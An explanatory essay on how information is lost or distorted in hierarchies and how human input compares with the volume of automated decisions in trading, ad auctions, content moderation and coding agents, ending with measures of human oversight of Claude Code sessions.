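Some information is lost by mistake. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's sketch, an owl had become a recognisable cat. The economist Oliver Williamson built on these experiments in a 1967 model of why firms stop growing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out Williamson's model in detail.

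Williamson called the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out *a*. It is below one because reports lose accuracy on the way up and instructions lose it on the way down. If *a* is the same at every step, the fraction that survives across n levels is

$$A = a^{\,n-1}$$

The number of levels depends on how many people each manager supervises. The table shows the results for an organisation with 10,000 front-line workers.

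| People per manager | Levels | Surviving if a = 90% | Surviving if a = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 66% | 81% |
| 5 | 7 | 53% | 74% |

An organization with smaller teams needs more levels, but each manager has more time for each subordinate. Halving the team size here preserves more information overall if it raises *a* from 90% to more than about 93%.

Williamson's explanation for the limit on firm size follows from the same formula. With ten people per manager and *a* at 90%, each new level multiplies the wage bill by ten but output by only nine. A firm whose wages start at half of its revenue net of other costs can raise its profit with each of the first six levels it adds, but the seventh produces a loss.

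The loss measured in bits can be larger than the fraction of intentions lost. Suppose a job centre sends a yes-or-no answer up to the ministry, both answers are equally likely, and each of four steps reverses it 5% of the time. The ministry gets the right answer 83% of the time but receives only 0.34 bits of the original 1 bit of information.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that monitoring could keep such errors in check, so that organisations could grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That is true of a single chain, but a ministry can also send inspectors or survey the public. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Clerks can also copy a written number exactly, which Bartlett's storytellers could not do with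 a story told from memory.

Field evidence suggests that the loss depends on what managers try to pass along. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over results (output control) with control over how people do the work (behaviour control). Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels. A single value of *a* for a whole organisation is therefore a considerable simplification.

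Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a manager with poor information asks poor questions, gets worse answers and so knows even less the next time. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions. It did not collapse in an earlier version, in which the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of questions. Control collapsed after they made answers worsen faster than that, a change they justify by Bartlett's finding that people distort material more when it seems less realistic to them. The simulation shows that this vicious circle is possible but does not establish that every organisation will fall into it.

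Warnings are especially easy to lose because any level can stop them. If each of four levels passes on 80% of genuine warnings, 41% reach the top. Garicano and Prat describe Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's comparison of two ways to evaluate a proposal, one in which every evaluator must approve it and one in which any single evaluator can. The results below apply this comparison to warnings, with two evaluators who each pass on 80% of genuine warnings and 10% of false ones.

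| Who must pass it on | Genuine warnings that get through | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators | 64% | 1% |
| Either evaluator | 96% | 19% |

A hotline that bypasses the hierarchy works like the second row. Its value depends on how much time the ministry can spend on false alarms.

### Why reading takes so long

Officials need time to read reports, even if they never make mistakes. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity. He asked how few of them could finish a task within a given delay if they could split it up, as they can when adding numbers or finding the largest. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, studied firms that must keep processing information and whose members read faster if they specialise. Garicano and Prat compare the two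 approaches using an example of four reports that each take one day to read.

| Arrangement | Days until the answer | Total days of reading | Days between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two subordinates read two each, and a boss reads their two summaries | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A boss and a subordinate read two each, then the boss reads the subordinate's summary | 3 | 5 | 3 |

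Radner's approach leads to the last arrangement, which gives the fastest answer because the boss reads original reports instead of waiting for summaries. Bolton and Dewatripont's approach leads to the second arrangement, which handles the most batches and looks more like an ordinary organisation chart.

The same choice arises for the 1,000 job centres. If an official takes a day to read each report or summary, the ordinary hierarchy needs ten days at each of three levels, or 30 days in all. Under Radner's approach, 100 officials would read ten original reports each. Each day after that, half of the officials still holding a summary would give it to the other half, leaving one summary after seven more days. This would take 17 days in all and require slightly less reading. However, the last official would be busy for all 17 days, whereas everyone in the ordinary hierarchy could start on a new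 batch after ten days of reading.

Delay reduces the information in a report because conditions change while officials read it. Suppose the national caseload drifts around its normal level, and 98% of any departure from that level persists to the next day. If the changes follow a normal distribution, then even with accurate reports, a 17-day-old total carries about 0.50 bits about today's caseload, and a 30-day-old total carries about 0.25 bits.

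This gives local offices an advantage in decisions that can't wait. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a central office that repeatedly divides resources among shops whose needs keep changing. Its formulas give these delays for 1,024 shops, counting each arithmetic operation as one step.

| Structure | Age of the data used | Operations |
|---|---|---|
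| The centre allocates to every shop | 14 steps | 3,073 |
| The centre allocates to 32 divisions, which allocate to 32 shops each | centre 18 steps, divisions 9 steps | 3,201 |

Using divisions takes about 4% more work. It lets choices among neighbouring shops use fresher data, while choices among divisions use staler data. The best size for the organisation shrinks as conditions change faster. Van Zandt assumes that sharing data takes no time or effort, so the delay comes from the calculation alone. Software has almost eliminated that delay for sums, but not for reports that someone has to read and judge.

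### Reports from people who want something

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone is trying to help. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when a better-informed person and a decision-maker have different aims, and lying carries no penalty, the informed person can credibly reveal only which of a limited number of ranges contains the truth.

Suppose a regional office needs between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The ministry wants to give the office exactly what it needs, but the office wants $5 million more. If the ministry believed precise requests, an office that needed $40 million would ask for $45 million. The ministry would learn to subtract $5 million, the office would then ask for $50 million, and the ministry could no longer infer the office's needs from precise requests.

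Vague requests can still inform the ministry. The office can say that its need is low (under $13.3 million), medium (up to $46.7 million) or high, and the ministry grants the average for that range, which is $6.7 million, $30 million or $73.3 million. An office that needs $46.7 million would like $51.7 million. The grants for "medium" and "high" are both $21.7 million away from that, so the office is indifferent between them. An office that needs less prefers "medium" or "low", and one that needs more prefers "high".

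Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general rule. If b is the extra amount the office wants as a share of the whole range, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. The number of intervals, N, must therefore satisfy

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

The bits follow from the lengths of the intervals.

| Extra the office wants | Credible messages | Bits | Typical error in the grant |
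|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | 2.55 | $5.7 million |
| $5 million | 3 | 1.40 | $12.6 million |
| $25 million or more | 1 | 0 | $28.9 million |

An honest report to the nearest million would carry 6.6 bits. A bias of 1% of the range therefore removes more than 60% of the information, and a bias of 25% removes all of it. Before it knows its own need, the office would also expect to do better if the ministry could believe its reports.

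These are the highest figures possible in this example. There is always another equilibrium in which the ministry ignores the office and the office has no reason to say anything useful. But the example is also unusually unfavourable to communication, with one office, one number and no audits. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) covers several cases in which more information gets through. If two officials know the same facts, the decision-maker can compare their reports and, under some conditions, get both to tell the truth by responding to any disagreement in a way that both dislike.

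Comparisons can be credible when absolute claims aren't. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to buy either one. She gains nothing by lying about which is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an office that exaggerates every budget request may be honest about which of two projects it needs more.

### When a report becomes a target

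A figure is harder to trust once somebody's pay or reputation depends on it. In 2014, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the Phoenix health care system, where waiting times counted towards staff awards and pay rises. Phoenix had reported that a sample of 226 veterans waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the investigators found that the average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for care without appearing on the official list. If reported waits stay close to the target however long veterans actually wait, the reports carry almost no information about actual waits.

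Soviet factories had similar incentives, because this year's output influenced next year's target. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes producers who understated what they could make and overstated the materials they needed. It also repeats a popular story that factories made tiny nails when the target was set by number and enormous ones when it was set by weight. The story may be embellished, but a single target for nails couldn't specify which sizes people wanted, even if everyone reported honestly.

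### Soviet plans, Chilean telexes and American forms

Soviet planners matched supply to demand with material balances, which listed the sources and uses of a good. According to *Material Balances*, the State Planning Committee began each annual plan by sending "control figures" down the hierarchy to enterprises. The economy had 12 million identifiable goods, but Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) reports that an annual plan included fewer than 30,000 balances, or fewer than one for every 400 goods. Planners left out millions of goods and lumped millions of others together.

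If each balance listed ten quantities at 10 bits each, the full set held about 3 million bits. Balances for all 12 million goods would have held 1.2 billion bits, though that figure depends on what counts as a separate good. The economist Alec Nove gave the count of 12 million in his 1983 book, but wrote only of "several million" types of goods and services in *Markets and Socialism*. Lower offices and enterprises settled much of what the central balances omitted, so 3 million bits is an estimate of what the centre handled, and the economy as a whole used far more.

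Chile tried a faster system in the early 1970s. Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government, used telex machines to send daily figures from nationalised factories to Santiago. A computer program compared each figure, such as output or absenteeism, with its expected range. If a figure looked abnormal, the factory had a chance to fix the problem before higher levels heard about it.

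If 100 enterprises each sent ten indicators a day, to the nearest percentage point, they would send about 6,600 bits a day, or 1.7 million over 250 working days. If 1% of the indicators were abnormal, reporting only which ones and their values would take about 150 bits a day, which a person could absorb in 15 seconds. Over a year, the full set of indicators would carry a little more than half as many bits as the Soviet balances did under the assumptions above, but with a delay of about a day instead of months. These figures describe Cybersyn's design rather than its actual traffic, because the system was still incomplete when the 1973 coup ended it.

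The telex machines also carried ordinary messages. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the network to find out about shortages and available transport. A 50-word message carries about 300 bits, as much as 45 of the indicators, and it can describe a problem that nobody has designed an indicator for.

The American public spends more than nine billion hours a year on federal paperwork, or about 27 hours per person, according to a 2021 executive order. At 10 bits per second, that would be about 320 trillion bits. This is an upper bound, because people spend much of the time reading instructions and looking for records. If an hour's work produces 50 new entries of 10 bits each, the total is about 4.5 trillion bits, roughly 26,000 times the entropy of all the votes in the 2024 presidential election.

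Very little administrative reporting shows the government what people want. Most of the hours people spend on it go to taxes, and the entries on a tax return determine what one person or company owes under existing rules. A taxpayer who thinks the rules are unfair fills in the same boxes as one who likes them.

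## How many decisions do automated systems make?

Decisions made by a computer are much harder to count than the reports job centres send to a ministry. When a web page loads, software may score thousands of advertisements to fill one space, which an engineer could count as thousands of decisions or as one. Estimates for trading, advertising and social media therefore depend heavily on what counts as one decision.

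### What counts as one decision

Decision throughput is the number of decisions a system makes per unit of time, under a stated rule for what counts as a decision. Suppose a woman opens a news site with one ad space. An exchange, a marketplace for such spaces, sends data about her and the page to 20 companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. Each company's software scores 200 ads, five companies bid, and the highest bid wins.

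| What one counts | Total for this ad |
|---|---|
| Inferences (a model scoring one ad for one person) | 4,000 |
| Choices about whether to bid | 20 |
| Bids | 5 |
| Auctions | 1 |
| Ads shown | 1 |

The number of auctions can also differ from the number of ads shown. A site may offer the same space through three exchanges, which results in three auctions for one ad, and an auction that attracts no bids results in no ad.

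The amount of calculation can change greatly without the person noticing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explained in March 2026 that its older models processed every pairing of a user and an ad separately. A newer model computes the signals about the user once per request and reuses them for every candidate ad. If all 20 companies in the example did the same, they would analyse the woman's history 20 times instead of 4,000, and she might still see the same ad.

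Most records also leave out decisions to do nothing. A trading program that checks a price 1,000 times without changing its order adds nothing to the exchange's records.

### Orders, quotes and trades

US brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that lets regulators follow an order from start to finish. Firms report each time they receive, create, send on, change, cancel or carry out an order. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the total at 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. Over 252 trading days, the 2024 figure comes to about 611 billion a day. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 projected 58 billion records a day.

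One order produces several events. If Ann uses an app to buy 100 shares, her broker may report receiving the order and sending it to an exchange, and the exchange may report receiving it and carrying it out. That makes four events, although Ann made the main decision and software chose only where to send the order. But people like Ann can account for very little of the daily total. If ten million people each placed 100 orders a day, at four events per order, they would produce 4 billion events, less than 1% of that total.

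Completed trades are far rarer. The *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists 111,948,312 US stock trades a day in 2025, up 58% from 70,981,618 in 2022. *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* (Sokobin, 2026), a summary by FINRA's chief economist, gives the 2025 figure as nearly 112 billion a day. It also puts the rise since 2022 at close to 60%, which matches the *Snapshot*, so "billion" is evidently a slip for "million".

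Other figures in the same document confirm this. Traders exchanged $828 billion of stock a day, which is about $7,400 per trade if there were 112 million trades, but only $7.40 if there were 112 billion. They also exchanged about 17.6 billion shares a day, so 112 billion trades would have averaged less than a sixth of a share each.

| US markets | Daily figure |
|---|---|
| Audit-trail events, 2024 average | 611 billion |
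| Options quotes, median day in March 2025 | 243.8 billion |
| Shares traded, 2025 average | 17.6 billion |
| Stock trades, 2025 average | 112 million |
| Options trades, 2025 average | 8.4 million |

In 2024, stock and options trades together averaged 87 million a day, so the audit trail recorded about 7,000 events for each completed trade.

Options account for much of the growth in quotes. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date, and a quote states the prices at which a trader would buy or sell that option. The SEC's staff calculated that the median number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many. That is roughly 29,000 quotes for each options trade. (A single trade can cover several options contracts, so counting contracts gives yet another total. SIFMA's *Monthly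 Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) reports 67.2 million a day for February 2026.)

Many of these quotes are near copies of one another. Suppose a company's options come with 20 expiry dates and 50 fixed prices, each in a version for buying and a version for selling, for a total of 2,000 options. When the share price moves by a cent, a dealer's program may revise its quotes for all 2,000 on each of ten exchanges, sending 20,000 new quotes in response to one new fact. Its competitors' programs do much the same. Each of these quotes adds very little information to the others, which is one reason message counts are a poor guide to algorithms' share of price discovery.

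### The source of the 178 trillion

The ad auction in the news site example is a form of real-time bidding. Geoghegan (2025) wrote in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, an explainer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in the US, that real-time bidding happens 178 trillion times a year across the US and Europe. The number comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which has taken legal action against the industry. ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) counts "broadcasts", in which an exchange sends out data about what someone is viewing and where they are. It estimates 294 billion broadcasts a day in the US and 197 billion in Europe, 491 billion in total. The average American is the subject of 747 a day.

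ICCL took these figures from a confidential industry source that covered 30 days, so outsiders can't easily check them. ICCL considers them too low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon. They are also more than four years old. ICCL warns that they measure how often companies broadcast data, not how many ads people see.

A message sent to 20 bidders could count as one broadcast or as 20. *How OpenX Trains and Serves for a Million Queries per Second* (Price, 2021) reported that OpenX, a large ad exchange, handled more than a million ad requests a second at peak times and over 1.5 trillion "bid transactions" on a typical day. The second figure is three times ICCL's total for the whole industry, so ICCL and OpenX can't have been counting the same thing.

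ICCL's tables attribute 7% of broadcasts in both the US and Europe to OpenX. That is about 34 billion a day, or an average of 400,000 a second, which is plausible for an exchange that handles just over a million ad requests a second at its busiest. A broadcast therefore seems to be one ad request, however many bidders receive it. If so, Geoghegan was roughly right to treat the 178 trillion broadcasts as auctions, although several exchanges may auction the same space.

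OpenX's 1.5 trillion bid transactions and 34 billion requests work out to about 44 transactions per request. That is consistent with a US Federal Trade Commission statement, quoted by Geoghegan, that an exchange may send each auction's data to dozens of bidders. This ratio is rough, because the two sets of figures date from different times and OpenX also has customers elsewhere. If it held across the industry, exchanges handled about 21 trillion bid transactions a day.

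| Rule | US and Europe, per day |
|---|---|
| Ad requests, as ICCL appears to count them | 491 billion |
| Bid transactions, if every exchange resembled OpenX | about 21 trillion |

OpenX also uses a model to predict how valuable each request is to buyers, and its servers can make 2.5 million such predictions a second. Most requests need an answer within 300 milliseconds, and the model may use about 15 of those. A person who acts at 10 bits per second could send three bits in 300 milliseconds.

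### Ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Meta has given only a loose figure for how often its models run. In an April 2026 post, it described a system that writes faster code for its AI chips and said this code serves "trillions of daily inference requests". It also mentioned billions of "AI-powered experiences" a day, from recommendations to chatbot replies. If the numbers were 2 trillion and 4 billion, Meta's models would handle 500 requests for each experience.

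Some of that multiplication happens because a single ad request may pass through several families of models. For example, one family might narrow millions of ads to a few thousand, and another might rank those. Each request can also involve many candidates, so the models could score many more ads and posts than there are requests. Meta does not separate ads from posts in these figures, and they can't be compared directly with ICCL's count.

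### Moderation decisions in the EU

Moderation is easier to count, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms report each decision. A platform that removes or restricts something a user has posted must explain why and send a copy of this "statement of reasons" to a public database. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about 9 million a day.

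Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the platforms had applied 99% of the decisions they reported uniformly across the EU and its closest trading partners. The database counts each decision once, however many countries it covers.

The six-month total varies enormously.

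| Date | Statements in the previous six months |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025 | over 10 billion |
| 24 June 2026 | 2.42 billion |
| 17 August 2026 | 3.65 billion |
| Early September 2026 | 3.80 billion |

The first figure comes from the blogger kamanda, in *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, and the next two from the European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page.

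A few online shops cause most of this variation. EPIC's *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024) reported that Google Shopping had filed over 2.8 billion of roughly the first 3.5 billion statements. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* found that Google Shopping still accounts for the large majority of statements in the database, filing hundreds of millions a month. Almost all of them concern product listings that fall outside what the service accepts. If Google Shopping went from 400 million statements a month to 200 million, the six-month total would eventually fall by 1.2 billion, nearly twice the number that the eight big social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025.

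The total also covers only the last 180 days, because older statements drop out of the search page, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An unusually busy month therefore raises the total at first and lowers it six months later, even if platforms are filing at a normal rate by then.

Between 24 June and 17 August 2026, the total rose by 1.23 billion. Platforms must have filed at least that many new statements, or about 23 million a day, compared with an average of 13 million a day over the previous six months. Amazon may account for part of the rise. On one page of 50 results that the European Commission displayed in August, 44 entries were identical Amazon notices about missing or faulty consumer information, and the other six were identical Google Shopping notices. A similar page in June had shown only Google Shopping and AliExpress. These pages aren't random samples, but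 they show how repetitive the entries can be. The platform, restriction and category of an entry on the August page together provide only about half a bit of information.

### How reliable is the 43%?

Platforms decide for themselves what "fully automated" means. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the 630 million statements that eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none fully automated, although Meta's half-yearly reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled almost every decision manual but reported making nearly all of them on the day users posted the material, which the researchers consider implausible. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partly automated but elsewhere reported very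 high levels of full automation.

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest filed 406 million of the 630 million statements. If these three changed how they use one label, the eight platforms' automated share could therefore shift by tens of percentage points without any change in how decisions are made.

The number of decisions is uncertain too. Platforms report their moderation both in the database and in half-yearly summaries, and the two should agree. The table shows, in millions, the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

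| Platform | Database | Half-yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| All eight, including YouTube ads | 625 | 794 |

According to the platforms' reports, the database misses about a fifth of these decisions. It also leaves out every post that a filter checked and allowed, and every ordinary choice about which posts to put at the top of a feed. If a platform's software checks 1,000 posts and removes one, the database records only one statement.

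### How many bits does one decision carry?

Measuring the outcome in bits avoids some of these problems. In the news site example, 4,000 ads competed for one space. If each was equally likely to win, learning which one appeared gives log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits. That figure is the same whether the companies ran their models 4,000 times or 20 times. Spread over 4,000 scores, it comes to about 0.003 bits each.

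Ads are far from equally likely, however, because the software tries to match them to the person. Suppose an observer knows the woman's general interests and can predict that one ad has a 50% chance of appearing, that nine others share 40% equally, and that the remaining 3,990 share 10%. The entropy is then

$$0.5\log_2 2 + 0.4\log_2 22.5 + 0.1\log_2 39{,}900 \approx 3.8\ \text{bits}$$

If the observer also knows that she put a pair of running shoes in an online basket an hour ago, the chance of the most likely ad might rise to 90%, with 9% shared among the next nine ads and 1% among the rest.

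| What the observer knows | Bits in the choice of ad |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 4,000 candidates | 12.0 |
| Her general interests | 3.8 |
| Her recent shopping as well | 0.9 |
| The programs and all the data they use | 0 |

The last row assumes that the software makes no random choices, so the ad is as predictable as the digits of π in Shannon's example.

Large totals depend heavily on which row is used. If each of ICCL's 491 billion daily broadcasts led to one such choice, the total would be 5.9 trillion bits a day at 12 bits per choice, but about 450 billion at 0.9 bits.

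Even the lower total counts the same information many times, because one instruction can determine many ads. Suppose a shoe company's marketing manager chooses among 16 equally likely bid levels, and the choice affects 100,000 ad spaces. Counted separately at 12 bits each, those ads carry 1.2 million bits. But to someone who already knows the programs and all their other data, the 100,000 ads together carry at most four bits, the amount in the manager's choice.

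## What is the ratio of human input to machine decisions?

The control-bandwidth ratio is human input in bits divided by the number of decisions, or bits of decision, that automated systems make in the same period. The marketing manager's four bits affect 100,000 ads, so she supplies 0.00004 bits per ad. Dividing by bits of decision gives a less stable answer because it depends on how those bits are counted. Her ratio is about 0.000003 if each ad counts as 12 bits, but 1 if all the ads together count as only the four bits in her choice.

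The ratio is a crude measure, not an established statistic, and nobody appears to have published one for a whole country. The "bit rate of democracy" Tang discusses covers only human input.

### The nearest published measures

Robot engineers use a similar ratio for a single operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from interaction effort (IE), roughly the time an operator spends instructing a robot, and neglect time (NT), which is how long the robot then works acceptably without her. The fraction of her time that the robot takes up is

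$$\text{robot attention demand} = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}$$

If an operator gives a robot instructions for 10 seconds and it then works for 90, the demand on her time is 10%, and in principle she could run ten such robots. Neglect time ends when the robot's performance drops below a chosen threshold, so time spent stopped at a tree doesn't count. The control-bandwidth ratio has no such threshold, so a million useless quotes lower it as much as a million useful ones. The robot measure can also mislead, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, and the operator can leave it alone for longer even though it is no better at its job.

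Neuman, Park and Panek (2012), in *Tracking the Flow of Information Into the Home*, compared the media available in American homes with the media people there used. For every minute of media consumed, 82 minutes were available in 1960 and 884 in 2005. They measured minutes rather than bits because they were studying consumption rather than network capacity. Keeping the counting rules fixed makes a trend readable, but the rules can go out of date. Their method treated the internet as one more medium alongside television and newspapers, and they thought theirs might be among the last studies for which counting medium by medium made sense.

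### The calculation for the United States

About 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election. If each sends three bits every four years, the whole country averages

$$\frac{150{,}000{,}000 \times 3\ \text{bits}}{126{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}} \approx 3.6\ \text{bits/s}$$

That is less than the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for one person.

American ballots also cover Congress, state and local offices, and often referendums. If each voter marks 40 contests over four years, at one bit each, the average rises to 48 bits per second, about what five people could send. But many voters choose the same party throughout the ballot, so their later choices add less information. If the first contest carries one bit and each of the other 39 carries 0.3, the average is 15 bits per second.

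At the other extreme, 330 million people sending 10 bits per second each would produce 3.3 billion bits per second, nearly a billion times the first figure. This total counts babies and sleeping people as senders, and it includes everything people do that no decision-maker will ever hear about. Card payments fall in between, averaging about 59,000 bits per second in 2024 if each carries 10 bits.

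The table divides these four figures by four measures of machine activity, each averaged over all hours, including nights and weekends. ICCL's older count of 294 billion US ad broadcasts a day, treated as ad requests, comes to 3.4 million a second. The SEC's figure of 154 trillion events in the 2024 audit trail comes to 4.9 million a second, and completed stock and options trades come to about 690 a second. The last column assumes that each ad request leads to one choice of ad worth 12 bits, for a total of 41 million bits a second. Its ratios are therefore in bits of human input per bit of machine choice, while those in the other three columns are in bits of human input per machine decision.

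| Human input | Bits per second | Per ad request | Per audit-trail event | Per completed trade | Per bit of ad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A three-bit vote every four years | 3.6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000007 | 0.005 | 0.00000009 |
| Votes in 40 contests every four years | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |
| Card payments at 10 bits each | 59,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 86 | 0.001 |
| Everybody at 10 bits a second | 3.3 billion | 970 | 680 | 4.8 million | 81 |

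The same count of ad requests can produce an alarming or a reassuring ratio, depending on which human input it is compared with. American software handles almost a million ad requests for every bit a voter sends, but Americans produce almost a thousand bits for every ad request.

### Which assumptions matter most

| Assumption | Lower and higher values | Changes the ratio by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
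| What counts as human input | Three-bit votes, or everything people do | 930 million |
| What counts as a decision in trading | Completed trades, or audit-trail events | 7,000 |
| What an ad choice carries | 0.9 bits, or 12 bits | 13 |
| What a voter sends in four years | 3 bits, or 40 bits | 13 |
| What counts as a decision at Google | Ad requests, or bid requests | 7 |
| How fast a person can send | 5 bits a second, or 20 | 4 |

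The ratio depends far more on which human activity counts as input than on anything else. Better measurements would hardly help, because the disagreement is about which activity to count. Whether a person can send 5 or 20 bits a second, which neuroscientists dispute, affects the ratio least.

The row for Google draws on two sources about its advertising business. In a US court case about that business, Google put the traffic at 55 million bid requests per second, while AdExchanger's *DOJ v. Google* reports about eight million ad requests per second for its ad server. One ad request can lead to several bid requests, so the figures may both be right. Neither source lists the countries covered, but both figures are probably worldwide totals, so dividing American votes by either would make the US ratio too low.

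### Do clicks count as human input?

Ranking systems receive far more signals from people than any election does. Suppose 200 million Americans each scroll past 500 posts a day and click on 5% of them. Each choice to click or not carries 0.29 bits for an observer who knows only that average. Together, these choices produce about 330,000 bits per second, over 90,000 times as much as the three-bit votes. Viewing time would add more.

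People can click only on the ads they are shown, and better ranking software gets more clicks. Meta (2026) reports that a new ad-ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, increased the click-through rate by 5% for targeted users. If people had been clicking on 1% of ads, the entropy of their clicks would rise from 0.081 to 0.084 bits per ad. Measured human input would rise by 4% because Meta changed its software, even if nobody's wishes had changed.

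A better measure is the information that a click gives about the person's preferences, once one takes into account what the system showed:

$$I(\text{click};\ \text{preference} \mid \text{posts shown})$$

Suppose half of an app's users like cooking videos, the other half like football videos, and everyone clicks only on the kind they like. When the app shows a new user a cooking video, her response gives one bit of information about her taste. Once the app is 99% sure that she likes cooking videos, her response to the next one gives only 0.08 bits. If people instead click on whatever is at the top of the screen, their clicks give no information about their taste. The same number of clicks can therefore give different amounts of information.

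Clicks also record only choices among the options the system offers. A user who would rather spend an hour less on the app, or see posts in date order, can't express that by clicking on posts. Voters face the same limitation when somebody else has drawn up the shortlist, but they can see the whole shortlist.

It seems reasonable to count clicks as input to a feed's ranking, measured by how much information they add to what the system already had. Adding them to votes in a national total doesn't make sense, because clicks and votes inform different decisions. A company could estimate how much information clicks add by showing some users a few random posts and comparing their responses with its predictions. Outsiders generally can't run that test, so any public figure for clicks is probably just the number of clicks.

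### Counting one choice several times

When a woman clicks on a shoe ad and buys the shoes, the ad system records a click, the shop records an order and her bank records a payment. Adding the three together counts most of her choice three times, because somebody who has seen the order learns almost nothing new from the payment. Machine decisions are also counted more than once when several exchanges auction the same ad space. A single choice can even appear on both sides of the ratio. When Ann orders 100 shares, her order is human input, but the four audit-trail events it produces would count as machine decisions.

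More seriously, the national table divides quantities that have little to do with each other. Votes affect shoe ads only through occasional laws about advertising. If Americans spent twice as long online next year, votes per ad request would halve without any change in how they govern themselves. The human input that matters for advertising includes marketing managers' budgets and bids, users' privacy settings and their clicks, corrected as above. For trading, it includes investors' orders and the instructions people give to trading programs.

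### Comparisons within one sector

The reliable comparisons follow one sector over time and count human input and machine decisions by the same rules. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's instructions, are convenient to study because their makers can log what both the user and the agent do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. If a typical prompt were 40 words long, the user would send about 240 bits, which is 24 bits per action or 0.017 bits per bit of output. Other agents may be similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

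Anthropic also used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The overall share depends on how finely one divides the work. At those rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the user would make 15 of the 50 decisions, or 30%. Splitting the same execution work into 400 smaller decisions would reduce the user's share to 21%.

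The average ratio of input to output also depends on the mix of users. A novice's prompt typically led to about 600 words of output and an expert's to 3,200. If their prompts were equally long, the experts' ratio would be about a fifth of the novices', and the average would rise whenever many beginners joined, even if nobody changed how they worked.

Human input fell fairly clearly within one group of users, Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared their use of Claude Code in February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The tasks also became harder, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so the employees were not simply doing the same work with fewer instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a further fall between August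 and December, from 5.4 human interventions per session to 3.3. The two series should not be joined, because the first ends at 4.1 in August and the second starts at 5.4, presumably because they count different things or different sessions.

The result can also depend on which human actions one counts. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Human input therefore falls with experience if measured by approvals, but rises if measured by interruptions. Interruptions count for more when input is measured in bits, because a permission request that a user approves 99% of the time yields only 0.08 bits on average, while a sentence explaining a mistake carries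 around 100.

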